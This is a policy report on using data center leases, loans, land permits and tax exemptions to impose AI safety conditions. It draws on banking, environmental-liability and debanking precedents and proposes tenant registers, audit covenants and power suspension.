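The remote-access rule made the identity of a data center's customers a legal matter. Within days, Citigroup and JPMorgan responded by proposing terms for a new loan to Bridge, of up to $6.6 billion, that would make the borrower responsible for following US export controls. A breach could let the banks declare a default. Citing Bloomberg, Dina (2026) reports in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that this wording is more specific than the usual sanctions clause. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said at the time that their firms had not changed their terms, because US banks faced the greater risk.

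That difference had narrowed a week later, when Standard Chartered and Singapore's three main banks were also demanding to know who used their clients' chips, according to 中财网's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026). Singapore's financial regulator told lenders to be vigilant. The Singaporean banks can be cautious without putting much of their lending at risk, because data centers make up only 3 to 5 percent of it, according to a CreditSights estimate cited in Tan's *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing* (2026).

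The Indonesian neocloud Zankore signed a $3.1 billion loan facility in September to buy Nvidia equipment. Its lenders are now asking whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia and what happens if Washington delays, denies or withdraws an export license. The lawyer Manoj Purush told Reuters that lenders may require proof of a license before they release money for chips. A lender that did so would be helping to enforce the government's licensing rules by withholding part of the loan. Purush also expects data center operators to ask customers who will use the computing and to report changes of ownership.

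*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four other loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders by late November, but none had collapsed. Private credit did not fill every gap. 中财网 reports that one fund withdrew from a $300 million loan for a Thai data center. Chinese banks are an alternative, but Garcia Herrero puts their share of Southeast Asian data center loans since 2023 at 12 percent, compared with 31 percent for banks in the region. A Chinese bank could replace the money, but the borrower would still need a US license to get the chips lawfully.

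### Customer checks against money laundering

Data center lenders have not had these duties long enough to show long-term results. Banks' duties against money laundering are the oldest and largest test of customer checks. A US bank must identify its customers, monitor transactions, and file a *suspicious activity report* when it suspects a crime involving more than certain amounts of money. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer. A landlord bound by a confidentiality clause has no such protection if it volunteers information about a tenant.

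US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Their systems raised about 16 million alerts in 2017, from which the banks filed 640,000 reports. At the median bank, investigators followed up on 4 percent of the reports. If that rate applied to all 640,000, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

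Banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and the follow-up rate doesn't count investigators who search the reports without contacting the bank. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report, 72 percent said they had used the banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. At the 11 banks whose costs the office studied, compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the smallest and under 1 percent at the largest.

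Over-reporting is partly a rational response to penalties. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) showed that when fines for missing a crime are very high, banks report nearly everything, and investigators can't tell which reports matter. A landlord facing a large fine for missing a dangerous AI project would have the same reason to report every tenant that bought a lot of power.

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, concluded that anti-money laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. This estimate leaves out crimes that the policy deterred, which nobody can count directly, and it depends on a guess at the total amount of criminal money.

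Identity checks also depend on the people who carry them out. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under international pressure, asked for it more often than firms in wealthy democracies. Enforcement can therefore improve even a simple check where a rule alone may not.

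Large banks sometimes fail too. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years, while three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Frontier AI would be easier to monitor in one respect, because it involves dozens of very large sites rather than billions of payments. But banks record every payment, and a data center landlord has no comparable record of what its tenants compute.

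### The Equator Principles

The Equator Principles are the closest existing model for a loan condition on a borrower's conduct. Ten banks adopted them in 2003 to manage the environmental and social harm from projects they finance, using standards from the World Bank's private-sector arm. The principles cover project loans in every industry for projects costing at least $10 million, so they can apply to data centers.

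A bank sorts projects by risk. For the riskiest, the borrower must assess the likely harm, consult affected communities and write a plan to limit the harm. The borrower then promises in the loan agreement to follow the plan, and an independent consultant checks the borrower's reports. The bank can therefore enforce a technical condition without judging every detail itself.

But the principles are voluntary and expressly create no liability to outsiders. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that banks that joined had stronger social and environmental policies than banks that didn't. This doesn't show that joining changed any project, since responsible banks may have been more likely to join.

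The Dakota Access oil pipeline tested the principles in the United States. Seventeen banks, many of them signatories, financed it with a $2.5 billion loan in 2016, despite opposition from the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. The version of the principles then in force generally let banks treat compliance with local law as sufficient in wealthy countries. After large protests, ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their shares of the loan in 2017. Oil began flowing that June. The sales did some damage to the project's reputation but didn't reduce its funding, because the banks had already committed and other investors bought their shares.

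Members can also leave easily, as JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo did in March 2024. JPMorgan is the lead lender for OpenAI's Abilene campus, so a voluntary AI standard built the same way could lose one of the banks whose participation matters most.

### Lenders and polluted land

US pollution law gave lenders a much stronger motive. The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owner or operator of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, even if someone else caused the pollution. It exempts a lender that holds property only as security and doesn't take part in managing it.

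In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court read that exemption narrowly. Fleet had lent to a cloth-printing company in Georgia, and after the company failed, Fleet hired a firm to auction some of its equipment. Inspectors later found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of asbestos, and the government spent nearly $400,000 on the cleanup. The court said a lender could be liable if its role in the borrower's finances gave it the capacity to influence how the borrower handled waste, even if it never ran the business day to day. The court expected lenders to respond by investigating how borrowers handled waste and charging riskier borrowers more.

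Many lenders did investigate, but many also withdrew. In an American Bankers Association survey of community banks soon afterward, more than 60 percent said they had rejected loans over possible environmental liability, and nearly half had stopped lending to certain kinds of business. The association was campaigning for an exemption, so its figures need caution. In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (1995) argues on theoretical grounds that making a lender fully liable can cause more accidents than making it partly liable. A lender that expects to pay for accidents charges the borrower more, which leaves the borrower with less to lose if an accident happens and so less reason to prevent one.

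In 1996, Congress changed the law so that a lender is no longer liable merely because it could influence the borrower. The lender can inspect the site, require a cleanup and enforce environmental covenants without becoming liable. It can also foreclose if it tries to sell the property within a reasonable time. It loses the protection if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance. The exemption thus encourages lenders to monitor borrowers without running their businesses.

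Banks kept checking land for contamination after 1996. Before lending on commercial land, they commonly require an environmental site assessment, in which a consultant follows a published standard to review records, visit the property and look for signs of contamination. An assessment costs a few thousand dollars for an ordinary site. Banks' lasting motive is to protect the value of their collateral, because contaminated land is hard to sell. A dangerous AI model gives a bank no such motive, since the building would be worth the same after the tenant left.

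### Operation Choke Point and fair access

The best-known cautionary example of using banks as gatekeepers is Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013. The US Justice Department investigated banks and payment companies that processed money for fraudulent merchants. It reasoned that a merchant can't take money from victims' accounts without a bank, so pressure on a few banks could stop many frauds.

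Critics said the pressure spread to lawful businesses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, had published a list of merchant types linked to higher risk, including payday lenders and ammunition sellers. Some banks closed the accounts of such merchants, who had not been charged with anything and had no one to appeal to. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee argued in a 2014 report that officials were using banks to suppress legal industries they disliked. The regulator withdrew the list that year, and the Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation had ended.

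Defenders replied that the department's actual cases rested on evidence of fraud. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million in 2014 to settle claims that it had ignored clear signs of fraud while a payment company moved about $2.4 billion through it. The signs included high rates of payments that customers' banks returned as unauthorized. The deposit insurer's internal watchdog later found that the insurer's role in the operation had been inconsequential, though it confirmed that some officials had pressed banks to stop dealing with payday lenders. Both sides can be right, because an investigation aimed at fraud may still frighten banks away from a whole industry.

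*Defunding Controversial Industries*, by Sachdeva, Silva, Slutzky and colleagues, used confidential loan data to study the effect on borrowers. It found that targeted banks cut lending to the affected firms and ended relationships with some of them. Most of those firms then borrowed from other banks on similar terms, so the banks' gatekeeping had little effect on the firms' total debt or investment.

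In August 2025 President Trump ordered US bank regulators to stop what the order calls "politicized or unlawful debanking", which includes refusing customers over lawful business activities that a bank disfavors for political reasons. Regulators must remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and look for banks that have refused customers this way. Under the order, banks should base decisions about customers on individual, objective and risk-based analysis.

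Training a powerful AI model is lawful, so a bank that refused a developer on general safety grounds might have to prove that its reasons weren't political. The bank would be safer asking the developer for a license that the law requires. The order works mainly through bank regulators and has little direct effect on private credit funds, which also lend to data centers. The Constitution also limits what officials can do. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not pressure the companies it supervises into punishing a group for its speech.

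### When financiers act, and when it matters

Financiers changed their behavior most when they could be penalized themselves. The Fleet Factors ruling led banks to inspect land, and US banks that feared penalties asked for an export clause before European and Asian banks did. The Equator Principles carried no threat of penalties, and banks could leave when membership became inconvenient.

The duty also has to depend on a fact that a lender can check. A lender needs little expertise to check for an export license or a site assessment, because someone else prepares the document. Suspicion of money laundering is much harder to verify, which is one reason banks file millions of reports.

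These features make lenders act, but whether the borrower has to change depends on whether it can find another lender. Firms hit by Operation Choke Point switched banks, and so did Green Mountain. Zankore can't avoid its problem by switching, because every lender that finances restricted US chips faces the same prohibition. The license therefore limits its choice of lenders even where money is plentiful.

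None of these data center lenders is known to have refused to lend because of how a developer managed the risks of its models. Today there is no license that a lender could ask to see, lenders face no penalty for not asking, and a lender that refused would have many competitors willing to make the loan.

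## Can governments attach safety conditions to land, permits and subsidies?

Governments can set conditions when they lease land to AI companies, let them build or give them tax breaks, and they already do so on jobs, energy and foreign ownership. In January 2025 the US government planned to require tests of AI models in its land leases, but the next administration dropped the plan. States and towns have some say over most other sites, but they have less expertise and compete with one another for investment.

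### The lease terms planned in January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), six days before leaving office. The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites that private companies could lease for *frontier AI data centers*, defined as those able to train a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best of its time. The companies would own the buildings, pay all the costs and pay fair market value for the land.

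Applicants would have to describe the training they expected to do at the site and how they would secure it. The departments would write terms into the leases, as far as the law and national security allowed. One term would require companies to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and physical security, including protection for model weights. Another would require them to report who had invested in the data center or in the models running there, and to keep out investors whom the departments considered a security risk.

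The order's testing requirement came closest to a safety condition. Any company that owned or operated a frontier data center on federal land would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to work together on evaluating models for national-security and other significant risks. The agreement would cover every model developed, run or stored at the site.

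This term required cooperation but set no standard for models to meet. It also didn't specify what would happen if the evaluators found a serious danger, so the departments would have had to settle that in each lease. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed voluntarily in August 2024 to let the institute test their models. The order would have made such cooperation an enforceable duty at federal sites.

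The testing term also relied on the signing company being able to provide the models. A landlord that only ran the building would have had to pass the duty down a chain of contracts like the one at Abilene.

### What replaced them

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before the Energy Department had asked for bids. That April, the department had only requested information from companies to help it plan. The replacement order, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), aims to speed up construction. It directs the Energy and Interior departments to offer land, the military to lease out suitable sites, and the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives. It contains no terms on model safety, but it doesn't forbid agencies to add them.

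The Energy Department then offered about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sets out general lease terms, which the table compares with the January 2025 plans.

| Planned in January 2025 | General terms at Oak Ridge |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of models with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Security standards that cover model weights | Security requirements for development and construction, with no mention of model weights |
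| Reports on investors, and power to exclude some | Kept, with a focus on foreign influence |
| New clean power that matches the site's use hour by hour | New power from any source, with a preference for nuclear and geothermal |
| Companies pay the costs | Kept |

The terms on foreign influence are stricter than those in any of the private leases described earlier. The department can review the project's participants throughout the lease, demand that a person or company leave the project, and end the lease if it can't reduce a serious risk. The tenant can't appeal the department's decision on a review. The tenant may also have to give notice before it borrows from lenders from certain countries, or before anyone from those countries gets remote access to the equipment.

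The Energy Department would have other rights that a private landlord seldom gets from a large tenant. It can refuse a sublease for "any justifiable reason" and enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency. The lease will also forbid any use that endangers the health and safety of workers, the community or the government. That wording suggests physical hazards at the site, though a lawyer could try to apply it to a dangerous AI model. The department could add an explicit term on model testing before it signs, and would be in a strong position to enforce it.

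At other sites, the government has mostly chosen companies that don't develop AI models. In July 2026 the Department of Energy picked the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky, for more than $100 billion in private money. The energy company NextEra will own the power plant. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes jobs, power supply and environmental cleanup, but mentions no conditions on AI models.

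That month the department's nuclear security agency also chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. NNSA (2026) says this is not a final award. The lease still depends on "safety and security evaluations", which probably concern the former nuclear weapons site rather than AI models. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, announced in March.

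If Brookfield or Amentum leases space to a cloud company, the government could use its right to approve subleases to vet that company, but probably not the AI developers that rent the company's computers.

A separate law lets military bases lease out land, through what the Army calls *enhanced use leases*. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that the government may keep inspection rights and regulatory authority over a data center on its land during and after construction. The July 2025 order makes military leases subject to security considerations. This gives a base commander good reason to ask who will enter the site, though the case for asking how a tenant tests its models is less obvious.

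Federal agencies also want to attract developers, which limits the conditions they can set. At the department's Idaho site, applicants pay for everything, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A developer that disliked a testing requirement could build on private land instead, unless the federal site offered something scarce, such as a quick power connection.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

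A government can reach far more sites by controlling permission to build. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would stop AI data center construction nationwide until Congress passed certain safeguards. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, with nine cosponsors.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would cover a site if it meets either of two tests:

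- People use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define.
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack.

Two of the eight-chip H100 servers described earlier would draw 20.4 kilowatts, so almost any large building designed for AI chips would meet the second test. The bill also covers buildings with several tenants, so it would bind landlords as well as hyperscalers.

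Existing data centers could keep running, but their owners couldn't upgrade them. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, but it counts server racks as part of a data center, so replacing old chips with faster ones might be illegal. If so, the moratorium would gradually affect every AI developer, including those that already had enough buildings.

Construction could resume only after Congress enacted three groups of safeguards and expressly ended the moratorium:

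1. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and don't threaten people's well-being, their rights or "the future of humanity".
2. Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent job losses.
3. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

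A law that addressed only AI safety would therefore not end the moratorium. The first safeguard also applies before a product is released, not before it is trained, so a company could train a dangerous model in an existing data center and use it internally without the government's approval.

The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without a comparable set of AI, labor and environmental laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) contains the same provision. The ban would take effect at once, before the United States had passed those laws itself. Few countries, if any, have such a set of laws, so the ban would probably cover close allies.

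A less noticed provision of the bill would help researchers trace who owns data centers. The Energy Secretary would publish a quarterly report listing "all financial vehicles" involved in operating each AI data center, and could use subpoenas and inspections to get the information. This would expose many of the special purpose vehicles behind large projects. The report would not have to include the names of tenants or AI developers, though Congress could easily add them.

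### The arguments over a national pause

Sanders argues that AI is changing society faster than Congress can understand it, and that a pause would give democracy time to catch up. Ocasio-Cortez blames the lack of federal law for harms such as surveillance, deepfakes and higher electric bills. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cites AI company leaders who have said they would support slowing down if others did too. The sponsors present the export ban as a way to stop an international race.

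Opponents argue that a pause would hand the lead in AI to China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a pause to waving a "surrender flag", and Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). The export ban only partly addresses this objection, because China makes some of its own chips and could keep building data centers.

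As a safety measure, the bill also fails to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. It would stop both from building new campuses, while both could keep training models in the buildings they already had. Supporters could reply that the whole industry would then want Congress to pass safety laws quickly.

Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium, according to Daly. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still listed the House version in committee and showed no action on the Senate version after its referral in March. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

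### State and local moratoriums

Local pauses have been far more successful. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums on data centers and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to Sanders's office. Vermont's bill would stop construction until July 2030 while the state's utility commission studies the effects. New York's bill would pause new data centers above 20 megawatts for three years, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce federal AI data center moratorium bill*.

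These measures mostly respond to worries about electricity prices, water, pollution and noise, which towns have long managed through zoning and building permits. The federal bill is the clearest example of a moratorium that also cites the risks of AI itself. Its findings quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

Local governments have sometimes objected to not knowing who would use a data center. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers after a developer proposed a campus near the city's drinking-water wells and wouldn't name the company behind it. A city in that position could require the developer to name the user before it approves the project, and it would need no expertise in AI to do so.

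Developers can avoid some local rules by building on federal land. Part of the Oak Ridge site is exempt from local zoning, although the Energy Department plans to coordinate with the city. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports that officials are using federal land partly to overcome local opposition.

### Tax breaks on equipment

More than 30 states exempt data centers from sales tax on equipment such as servers and cooling systems. The exemption is valuable because AI chips are expensive. The 200-megawatt campus described earlier would hold $5.6 billion of equipment, so a 6 percent sales tax would add $336 million, or about 4 percent of the campus's total cost. The owner would pay the tax again each time it replaced the chips.

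There is some evidence that tax exemptions affect where companies build. In 2009 Microsoft moved its new cloud service out of a data center in Washington State, citing a change in tax law there, and the state created a new exemption the next year. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by data centers receiving the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

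The Virginia figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe what companies would have done without the tax break. It is also unusually high. The economist Timothy Bartik estimated in 2018 that typical incentives change between 2 and 25 percent of businesses' location choices. Data center companies may respond more strongly than most because they spend so much on taxable equipment and can serve customers from many places. But power and land are now so scarce that a tax break may matter less than it did in 2019.

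States already attach conditions to these exemptions. Virginia has required most applicants to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. Illinois made its exemption depend on investment, jobs, and either carbon neutrality or a green building certificate. Officials can check these conditions using payroll records, receipts and certificates, without judging how the data center uses its computers.

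A state could add a safety certificate to that list if a competent body issued one. The exemption would also let the state deal directly with the company that buys the chips, even if that company rents the building, because Virginia and some other states extend the exemption to tenants. To learn about a cloud company's customers, the state would still have to require the cloud company to check them.

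A company determined to avoid oversight could pay the tax and keep operating, so the state couldn't stop a dangerous project by withdrawing a tax exemption. But because the penalty is mild, the condition is easier to justify legally and less harmful if officials make a mistake.

### Legal and practical limits

Federal law could override, or *preempt*, state safety conditions. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that called for one national AI policy in place of differing state laws. An executive order can't cancel state laws by itself, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt those it considers too burdensome. The order had told the officials drafting that request to leave most state laws on data center infrastructure alone. A noise limit would clearly be exempt, but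 a permit condition on model testing might count as AI regulation.

A state's reasons for restricting data centers could affect whether courts uphold the restrictions, as they did in a dispute over nuclear power. In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law left radiation safety to federal regulators, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that the state was trying to avoid economic costs. If Congress similarly left AI safety to federal regulators, a state could probably still pause data centers to protect its power supply, but a pause meant to prevent dangerous AI would be much easier to challenge.

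Local governments are further limited to the powers their state gives them. Zoning laws generally regulate how people use land, not who the users are or what products they make. A town can require a quieter cooling system because neighbors would hear the noise, but it would struggle to show that an untested AI model harms those neighbors more than people in another state.

Competition for investment also weakens conditions. A state that required a safety certificate would risk losing data centers to a neighbor that didn't, and AI developers could still serve the first state's customers from next door. States have often competed to offer larger tax breaks, though public anger over electric bills has made some reconsider. By March 2026, Virginia officials were debating whether to scrap the state's tax exemption. A federal condition would leave developers fewer alternatives, but they could still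 consider building abroad. The US government could set conditions there through its control over chip exports, as it did when it required customer checks at the planned campus in the United Arab Emirates.

Most of these conditions also bind only new projects. Once a developer has a permit and has started building, state law usually protects the project from later changes to local rules. A new permit condition therefore wouldn't affect AI data centers that are already running unless they expanded. Conditions on tax exemptions could reach existing sites sooner, because their owners have to buy new chips every few years. But some states have promised companies exemptions that last for decades, and those companies could sue if the state added terms.

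Finally, few local officials can judge an AI developer's safety practices. A county planning board is no better equipped to recognize a dangerous model than the grid officials who can order large electricity users to cut back. The board could ask for a document that already exists, such as the safety framework that a 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish. It could confirm that a developer had published the framework, but not that the framework was adequate or that the developer was following it.

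## Would safety conditions in leases and loans work?

Landlords could usefully record who occupies the largest data centers. Using a lease or loan to make developers careful is much harder. It would require an outside assessment of the developer's safety work, a contract that binds the developer, and a landlord or lender willing to lose money by enforcing that contract.

### Five possible duties

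The duties below run from keeping records to cutting the power. The thresholds and deadlines are illustrative.

1. *Tenant register.* A landlord gives a public authority the name of every tenant that takes at least 1 megawatt for its computers, and the names of that tenant's ultimate owners. It reports changes within 30 days.
2. *Threshold report.* When one tenant and its affiliates pass 25 megawatts across all of a landlord's sites, the landlord tells the authority within ten days. The tenant must then name any customer using more than 25 megawatts of that capacity.
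3. *Audit term in the lease.* Before switching on a hall, and every year afterward, the tenant gives the landlord a certificate for each developer that uses more than 25 megawatts there. An independent auditor issues it, and it states that the developer's safety controls are working. Without it the tenant gets no more space, and after 90 days the landlord may end the lease.
4. *Audit covenant in the loan.* The landlord promises its lender to put the audit term in every large lease and to enforce it. If a certificate is missing, the lender may withhold the next installment and, after 90 days, declare a default.
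5. *Suspension on order.* The landlord cuts the power to a particular hall, for a stated period, when a public authority named in the law orders it in writing. The law protects the landlord from the tenant's claims.

A tenant with 25 megawatts could run about 19,600 H100 chips. At the speed Heim and colleagues assumed, those chips would take about nine months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a 25-megawatt threshold would catch a frontier-scale run but exclude most ordinary tenants. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act uses the same threshold and would require sites of that size or larger to report their electricity and water use, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

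Reporting on use has also been proposed before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) listed "data centre usage reports" among the next steps for national regulation, alongside risk assessments and pre-approvals.

### What lenders already ask about AI

Some loan agreements already mention AI. LexisNexis' *New AI Provisions in Credit Agreements Tracker!* (2025) began tracking such terms in publicly filed agreements in February 2025. It says parties include these terms for reasons such as AI's possible effect on the borrower's business.

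The law firm Goulston & Storrs suggests more specific terms in *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, 2026). Borrowers that depend heavily on AI should promise to maintain reasonable AI governance frameworks, internal controls and risk policies. Lenders might also ask them to report material model failures and to state that they know of no misuse of their models. Bloomberg Law's *How AI Training Data Disputes May Shape Lending Risks* (2025) recommends covenants on intellectual property rights, because lawsuits over training data could weaken the borrower's credit.

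These terms protect repayment, so a lender would probably hear about a faulty model that was losing customers. It might not hear about one that could help design a weapon, because such a model may sell very well and never count as a failure. Goulston & Storrs also think AI terms are "unlikely to become a uniform market standard" soon.

No publicly available lease or loan appears to make space or credit depend on how a developer manages the dangers of its models. One could exist without being publicly known, since most of these contracts are confidential.

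Lenders can seek a safety condition when they finance chips. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* describes banks reshaping customer contracts during negotiations and warns that changing them after signing is much harder. Lenders also want live reports on the computing service's performance, with triggers that let them stop advancing money if it gets worse. A missing safety certificate could be another trigger.

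### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Both audit duties need a certificate that no recognized body issues yet. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could eventually produce one. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

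- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and originally had no timetable or penalties (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

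An audit term in a lease could keep a developer from moving into its next data hall if the auditor found that the developer's controls were failing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that independent evaluators today "can look and warn, but not stop". They describe three steps toward outside control. A developer publishes who can stop its work, it signs a contract that gives an outsider that power, and a law then makes the arrangement binding. The audit term would be a contract of the kind described in the second step.

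But the landlord would have to ask for the auditor's findings. If it asked only whether the developer had hired an auditor, all six companies could answer yes by January, and the landlord would learn nothing. The commitments with dates don't set a common format for the findings or a standard for passing, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about similar controls.

The check would also reach few of the companies that signed. Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly own their buildings, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing from Microsoft or Amazon, whose leaders attended the White House lunch but didn't sign. So a landlord would often have to rely on Microsoft or Amazon to pass the condition on to OpenAI or Anthropic. The check might be more useful for overseeing developers outside the accord, because a landlord could ask them for the same certificate.

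### Three kinds of site

SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 2 and appears to own the buildings, so duties that covered only landlords would not apply there. If the law also covered owners that use their own buildings, SpaceX would have to list itself in the register. It would also have to name Anthropic or Cursor if either used more than 25 megawatts. The audit term could go only in SpaceX's computing contracts, because there is no lease. A lender could ask for the covenant only if SpaceX borrowed against the campus or accepted such a term in its general debt. An order to suspend power would have to go to SpaceX or the utility.

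At Microsoft's site in Georgia, QTS appears to own the building and OpenAI is probably one of the users. QTS would enter Microsoft in the register. OpenAI's name would appear only when Microsoft answered the threshold report, and that answer could soon be out of date. The audit term would need Microsoft's agreement, and landlords compete to have Microsoft as a tenant. A loan covenant would add a contract with the lender but wouldn't give QTS any more influence over Microsoft.

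Leases do sometimes pass on duties, but usually from tenant to landlord. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a draft federal compact for data center companies would have applied to the capacity they lease as well as the sites they own. The firm expected large tenants to respond by requiring landlords to prove that they complied. An audit term would instead require the landlord to make demands of its largest customer.

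Conditions are most practical at a neocloud's site, such as TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus. TeraWulf leases to Fluidstack, and Anthropic is probably the main user. The register would list Fluidstack, and the threshold report would list Anthropic. Fluidstack needs space and a guarantor more than Microsoft does, so it has less power to reject an audit term. The lenders that finance the chips could also add a covenant, since their borrower leases the chips directly to Anthropic. A suspension would affect few other customers, because the building has one main customer. But Google can take over the leases if Fluidstack defaults, so the audit term would have to bind any replacement tenant too.

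The table scores the duties by the four tests of a gatekeeper.

| Duty | Knowledge | Power | Motive under current law | Hard to get around? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant register | Good for tenants, poor for their customers | Fair, since leases often forbid disclosure | Poor | Good, if owners must register their own use |
| Threshold report | Good for electricity, fair for customers | Fair, for the same reason | Poor | Fair, since a developer can split its capacity |
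| Audit term in the lease | Poor without a certificate, good with one | Fair before signing, poor afterward | Poor | Poor, unless other landlords ask too |
| Audit covenant in the loan | Poor without a certificate, fair with one | Fair until the last installment | Poor | Poor, unless other lenders ask too |
| Suspension on order | Landlord needs none, because the authority decides | Good where the landlord runs the electrical room | None until a law allows the order | Fair, since work can move to other sites |

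A law with penalties would raise the scores for motive, and a law that overrode confidentiality clauses would make the register and the report work well. The audit duties would still depend on the certificate.

### A breach followed to its end

Suppose a landlord's special purpose vehicle has borrowed $1.95 billion against the 200-megawatt campus described earlier and collects $182 million a year, after costs, from a neocloud that serves a single developer. The loan contains the audit covenant and the lease contains the audit term. In March the auditor refuses to certify the developer because its staff skipped tests for dangerous abilities.

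The neocloud tells the landlord, the landlord tells the lenders, and the 90 days begin while the developer's models keep running. The developer may do the tests, in which case the covenant would have achieved its purpose.

If there is no certificate by June, the loan is in default even though nobody has missed a payment. Lenders are used to breaches of this kind. Fortune (2025), citing figures from the advisory firm Lincoln International, reported that covenant defaults had risen from 2.2 percent in 2024 to 3.5 percent.

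The lenders then vote, and they could waive the breach for a fee. A fee of 0.25 percent would earn them $4.9 million while the rent kept coming in. The banks that negotiated the covenant may also have little money left at risk. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reports that large banks have been trying to transfer the default risk on these loans to other investors.

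If the majority demands its money anyway, the landlord's company can't repay the loan, because doing so would take more than ten years of rent. If the landlord has other loans with *cross-default* clauses, which make a default on one loan a default on another, those lenders can demand repayment too.

Quinn Emanuel expects data center lenders to act like lenders on other commercial property. In its example, a borrower defaulted on a $149 million office loan and the investors' trustee sued. A court appointed a *receiver* to manage the property, and the trustee moved toward foreclosure. A receiver is meant to preserve a property's value, so one at the campus would normally keep the neocloud as a tenant and collect the rent.

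The neocloud has also broken its lease, because it never produced the certificate. The receiver or a new owner can therefore try to evict it, in court if necessary. The building has specialized cooling and power equipment and would be expensive to convert, so the most likely buyer or next tenant is another AI company.

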